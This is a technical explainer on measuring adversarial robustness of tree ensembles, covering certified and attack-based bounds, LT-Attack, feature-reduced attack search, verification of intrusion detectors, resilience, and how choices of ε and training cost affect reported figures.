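Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust test error, and attacks give an upper bound. The gap between the bounds consists of correctly classified inputs with neither a certificate nor a successful attack. Even an exact figure depends on the perturbations allowed, the inputs evaluated and the size of ε.

### Two bounds and the gap between them

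For Andriushchenko and Hein's MNIST model at ε = 0.3, robust accuracy is at least 84.2% by the tree-wise bound and 87.5% by exact verification. Without the exact check, the true value could lie anywhere between 84.2% and the share of images that survived the best available attack. A wide gap between those two figures can come from a loose verifier or a weak attack, and the cause can't be determined from the figures alone.

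When robustness is measured as a distance, the certified radius is a lower bound on r* and the distance found by an attack is an upper bound. The table gives the average ℓ∞ values that *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* reports for ordinary boosted ensembles. The certified radii come from the merging method. LT-Attack is the paper's own attack, and Cube is Andriushchenko and Hein's random search. HopSkipJump and SignOPT use only the predicted label.

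| Dataset | Certified radius | Exact r* | LT-Attack | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
| diabetes | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| webspam | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| MNIST 2-6 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.277 | 0.480 |
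| MNIST | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 |

On MNIST, SignOPT overestimated r* by a factor of roughly 14, an approximate ratio because the exact MNIST value averages only 50 images and the others average 500. An attack that does well on one dataset can also do poorly on another. Cube, for example, was the best of the three older attacks on images and the worst on breast-cancer.

Weak attacks also distort comparisons between models. Robust training raised the exact average r* on MNIST from 0.014 to 0.270, a factor of about 19. The distance measured with SignOPT rose from 0.195 to 0.513, a factor of only 2.6.

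A weak attack can reverse the ranking of two models. On the phishing data of Rajhans and Khawarev, XGBoost's robustness index was 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack, while a random forest scored 0.915 and 0.793. XGBoost therefore ranks first under ZOO but far behind the forest under Square Attack. When Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost with examples from Square Attack, its index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under that attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. Judged by ZOO alone, the training would have seemed harmful. The gain under Square Attack is only an upper bound, measured with the same attack used in training.

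### Moving between leaf configurations

LT-Attack finds perturbations much closer in size to r* because it searches over leaf configurations (one leaf per tree) instead of points. It starts from a random misclassified input and finds the point nearest to x in that input's configuration. It then checks the configurations that differ in exactly one tree's leaf, moves to the misclassified one closest to x, and repeats until none is closer.

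The algorithm can skip a tree if the current nearest point does not touch the edge of that tree's leaf box, because changing the tree's leaf cannot bring the attack closer. For each remaining tree, the algorithm intersects the boxes of all the other trees and walks down the tree to find the leaves that overlap this intersection. On MNIST, with 400 trees, it examined about 368 configurations per step on average, which takes roughly as much computation as one ordinary prediction. Label-only attacks usually need hundreds of predictions per step.

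The search can stop before it finds the nearest attack. In the three-tree running example, the input x = (0.45, 0.25) has margin 5 and its nearest attack is at (0.4, 0.2), so r* = 0.05. The search might start from (0.7, 0.1), where T1 gives −1, T2 gives +2 and T3 gives −3. The nearest point to x with these same leaves is just over 0.15 away. Both T1 and T2 have to change leaves to reach the closer attack, but changing T1 alone gives a margin of +1, so the search stops at about 0.15, three times the true distance.

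From the final configuration, any one leaf change that would bring the input closer also raises the margin above zero. Making several of these changes together raises it further, so neither a single change nor a combination of them gives a better attack. In the example, the closer attack needs a T2 leaf that no single valid change can reach.

LT-Attack reduces the problem by starting from 20 random inputs, adding random noise when it gets stuck, and keeping the best result. Where the averages cover the same inputs, its distances on ordinary boosted ensembles were 5% to 49% above r*, with the largest excess on MNIST 2-6. For random forests, the excess was at most 17%. An attack on MNIST took 0.24 seconds, compared with 375 seconds for the MILP.

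Cascioli and colleagues later found that Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster than LT-Attack at the same success rate. However, they used Veritas only to find any attack within a fixed distance, whereas LT-Attack tries to minimise the distance.

### Reusing earlier attacks

Attacks on a model tend to resemble one another, so earlier attacks can guide the search for new ones. Cascioli and colleagues used an exact solver to generate 10,000 attacks on an MNIST model and found that the pixels changed in more than 5% of the attacks made up less than 10% of all pixels.

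The method finds the features that attacks change frequently and holds every other feature at the input's own value. Many branches then become unreachable, and deleting them leaves a smaller ensemble to search. The method starts with the 5% of features that earlier attacks changed most often and tests them on 100 inputs. It adds more, up to 40% of all features, until a statistical test gives 90% confidence that the reduced search misses an attack on fewer than a quarter of the inputs.

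An attack on the reduced ensemble is always an attack on the full one, because the two give the same output whenever the fixed features keep their values. But the full ensemble can have attacks that the reduced one lacks. In the running example at x = (0.5, 0.5), if the method lets only x1 change, T3 always gives +1 and the margin never falls below 2. The reduced search therefore finds no attack even at ε = 0.3, where the full ensemble has one.

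The reduced search alone can't certify anything because it can miss attacks. It did so on 7.5% of inputs on average, and on 17.1% in the worst experiment. A mixed version runs the full search whenever the reduced one fails or runs out of time. With an exact solver, its yes-or-no answers stay exact as long as the full search finishes, but its distances do not. It keeps the first attack from the reduced search, and a closer one may use other features, so an average r* computed this way is an overestimate.

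On average, the reduced search was 9 times faster than the full search, and the mixed version was 4 times faster. The mixed version saves time only on inputs that have attacks, because a robust input still needs the full search after the reduced search fails to find an attack. In these tests it needed the full search only 10.5% of the time, because the chosen distances made most inputs vulnerable. The saving would be much smaller for a robust model.

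### A robust detector and unfamiliar attacks

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, applied exact verification to network intrusion detectors. The data came from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a standard benchmark whose original version contained many labelling errors. Each input is a flow, which summarizes one network connection in 82 numbers. The models were a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost ensemble of 300 trees of depth 8, each with its alarm threshold set so that about 1% of harmless flows would trigger it.

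The attacker starts from a known attack and tries to bring its score below the threshold. The attacker may change only 42 features, mainly the number, size and timing of the packets their own machine sends, along with totals and rates for the whole flow. The server's responses, the protocol fields and the packet header flags stay fixed.

Zaro measured ε in standard deviations of the log-transformed features. An ε of 0.2 lets a typical feature grow or shrink by a factor of about 1.9, and an ε of 0.5 by a factor of about 5. Zaro used the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues to search the allowed perturbations for an evasion, adding constraints that kept whole-number features whole and each minimum, mean and maximum in order. The search covered up to 200 flows from each of six attack families in each of five random splits of the data.

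| Model | Exact detection, ε = 0.2 | Exact detection, ε = 0.5 | Detection of unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8–99.9% | 98.8–99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.3–99.7% | 40.2% |

The figures are ranges because the solver left 49 of roughly 20,000 checks undecided. It found 55 evasions. For XGBoost at ε = 0.5, a search that changes one feature at a time had already lowered detection to 99.2%. If both tests used the same flows, most of the undecided flows are probably evasions, and the true figure is close to the certified 99.3%.

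Zaro suggests, but did not check, that the trees are so robust because many of their splits use features the attacker can't change. This would also help explain the contrast with Rajhans and Khawarev, who let every feature change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their XGBoost models for three other network datasets had robustness indices between 0.30 and 0.46 under Square Attack. The data and scaling also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the unchangeable features.

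Wrongly freezing a feature is riskier than allowing too many perturbations. If an attacker can influence a frozen feature, for instance by provoking a different response from the server, the certificate does not cover that attack. A certificate that covers impossible flows as well as possible ones is still correct, although an evasion found among them may be useless to a real attacker. In the heuristic attacks, most perturbed flows were impossible because they broke some arithmetic rule, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration.

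The last column of the table comes from a different test. Zaro retrained each model without one family of attacks, measured the share of that family's flows it detected, and averaged over the six families. Both tree models detected at least 97% of unseen denial-of-service attacks, whether from one source or many. XGBoost detected only 10% of unseen port scans and 4% of unseen password-guessing attacks, and the forest detected about half of each.

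The forest's detection rate for port scans varied widely around its average, from over 80% in two of the five splits to about a quarter in the other three. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, average detection of unseen families was higher, at 83.3% for the forest and 71.0% for XGBoost, but still well below the models' robustness on that dataset.

The lowest detection rate under any of the heuristic attacks at ε up to 0.2 was 99.7% for both tree models, but the forest caught almost twice as many unseen attacks as the other model. The certificates cover small changes to known attacks, and a new kind of attack can lie far outside every certified ball, so this difference does not mean the certificates are wrong.

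### Robustness between the test inputs

Robust accuracy can also be a poor guide to inputs very close to the tested ones. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* reports an average LT-Attack distance of 0.038 over 500 test inputs and 0.025 over 5,000 for the same robustly trained ijcnn1 model.

*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) argues that a good robustness result may be luck. Its example is one small tree and two test sets of ten points each, with the points in nearly the same positions in both sets. The tree is 90% accurate on both, but its robust accuracy is 70% on one and 40% on the other, where more points lie near a decision boundary.

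Resilience is a proposed alternative to robustness. A model is resilient at x if it is robust at x and no attack on any input z in a small neighbourhood of x changes the model's prediction for z. The second condition does not require the prediction for z to be correct, because the true label of z is unknown.

If the attacker can move every feature by up to ε and the neighbourhood is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ, resilience is the same as ordinary robustness at radius ε + ρ. Any point within ε + ρ of x is within ε of some neighbour, and if the model is resilient, a chain of short steps links that neighbour back to x without changing the prediction. In the running example, r* at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.3. With ε = 0.2, the model is resilient there for ρ = 0.05 but not for ρ = 0.15, because the attacker can move the neighbour (0.5, 0.35) to (0.4, 0.2), where the prediction flips. An existing ℓ∞ verifier can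 therefore check resilience in this case by using radius ε + ρ.

The definition adds more when the attacker can change only a few features, as in the experiments of Calzavara and colleagues, where the attacker changes one. Their verification method first analyses the model without any test data:

1. For each tree, find the boxes of inputs from which an attack could reach a leaf with a different label.
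2. Collect the boxes from all the trees. The ensemble's vote can change only if some tree's vote changes, so these boxes contain every unstable input.
3. Drop a box if the ensemble certainly gives one label both before and after the attack. If this is unclear, split the box and check the pieces.
4. Stop when nothing is left to split or after a set number of rounds.

A test input then counts as resilient if an exact verifier finds it robust and its neighbourhood overlaps none of the remaining boxes. Some of these boxes may contain stable inputs, so the result is a lower bound on resilience. For an upper bound, Calzavara and colleagues drew 100 random neighbours of each test input and looked for one where the model was not robust.

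The two bounds on resilience were usually close. On two classes of the Sensorless motor data, a forest of seven trees had a robust accuracy of 98.5% and a resilience between 91.2% and 93.5%. A single tree of depth 5 had an accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 93.3%, but a resilience of only about 40%. The neighbourhood radius was 0.03, so most of the test inputs must have been robust by only a small margin.

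The analysis is slow because it covers the whole input space. On the diabetes dataset, with eight features and trees of depth 3, it took seconds for 9 trees and about 16 minutes for 17, using 20 threads. Early tests on MNIST suggested that it would scale poorly to 784 features. However, it only has to run once per model, and stopping it early still gives a valid lower bound. Resilience also requires choosing ρ, and a small ρ would not include the unseen attacks in the intrusion study.

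### Choosing ε

A single ε for all features suits images because every pixel has the same unit. In a table, one column may hold ages and another incomes. Rescaling makes the numbers comparable, but it doesn't make the features equally hard to change. In the intrusion study, even after taking logarithms, the largest change allowed by a budget of 0.2 was a factor of 1.4 or less for a quarter of the features and 2.8 or more for another quarter. When the real limit on changing each feature is known, the user can divide each feature by its limit and set ε to 1, and every ℓ∞ method works unchanged.

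*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* sets ε for each dataset to the value at which attacks remove 10% of an ordinary random forest's accuracy. This gave 0.06 for German credit data, 0.0033 for the Adult census data and 0.00015 for payment fraud.

These values don't directly reflect what an attacker could do. If ages span 70 years and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0033 is less than three months. The study also replaces categories with whole numbers, which puts them in an arbitrary order. If a feature has 21 categories spaced evenly from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.06 lets it change only to an adjacent category in the list, even if one further away is more similar. A yes-or-no feature can't change at all at that ε.

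The 10% target also did not carry over from one forest to another. In the main comparison on the fraud data, the ordinary forest's accuracy fell from 77% to 10% at the chosen ε, a relative loss of 87%. Robust accuracy at a single ε can therefore depend heavily on details of the model, so a curve over several values of ε is more informative.

Reports of robust accuracy should also give ordinary accuracy and the class balance. If a model always predicts the larger class, no perturbation changes its predictions, so its robust accuracy equals that class's share of the test set. On the fraud data, the study found signs that some of the boosted models had traded accuracy for robustness in this way.

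### What the figure costs

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* also timed the training and exact verification of eight model types on six datasets. The fastest robust methods, GROOT and robust splitting, trained forests in about four seconds or less. Treant needed 9 to 48 minutes on datasets of at most 1,000 samples, and did not finish tuning, training and verification within 48 hours on the larger ones.

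Fast training did not lead to fast verification. Forests from GROOT and robust splitting took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while robustly boosted stumps took about a tenth as long to verify as to train. The study used a general MILP solver for every model, though stumps did not need one because Andriushchenko and Hein's search over one feature at a time gives the exact answer in milliseconds.

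Verification takes more time during tuning, because a robustness figure must be computed for every candidate model. The researchers limited this time by verifying candidates only on the validation set, a small subsample of the data. They also found that a forest with a tenth of the trees could often replace the full one when choosing ε, which cut verification time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000. Tree depth had to stay close to its final value, because deeper trees were vulnerable to smaller changes on the larger datasets.

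An ordinary forest tuned for robustness sometimes had nearly the same robust accuracy as the best robust method. On the Adult dataset, the tuned forest reached 84%, compared with 85% for the best robust method, and trained in 0.27 seconds.
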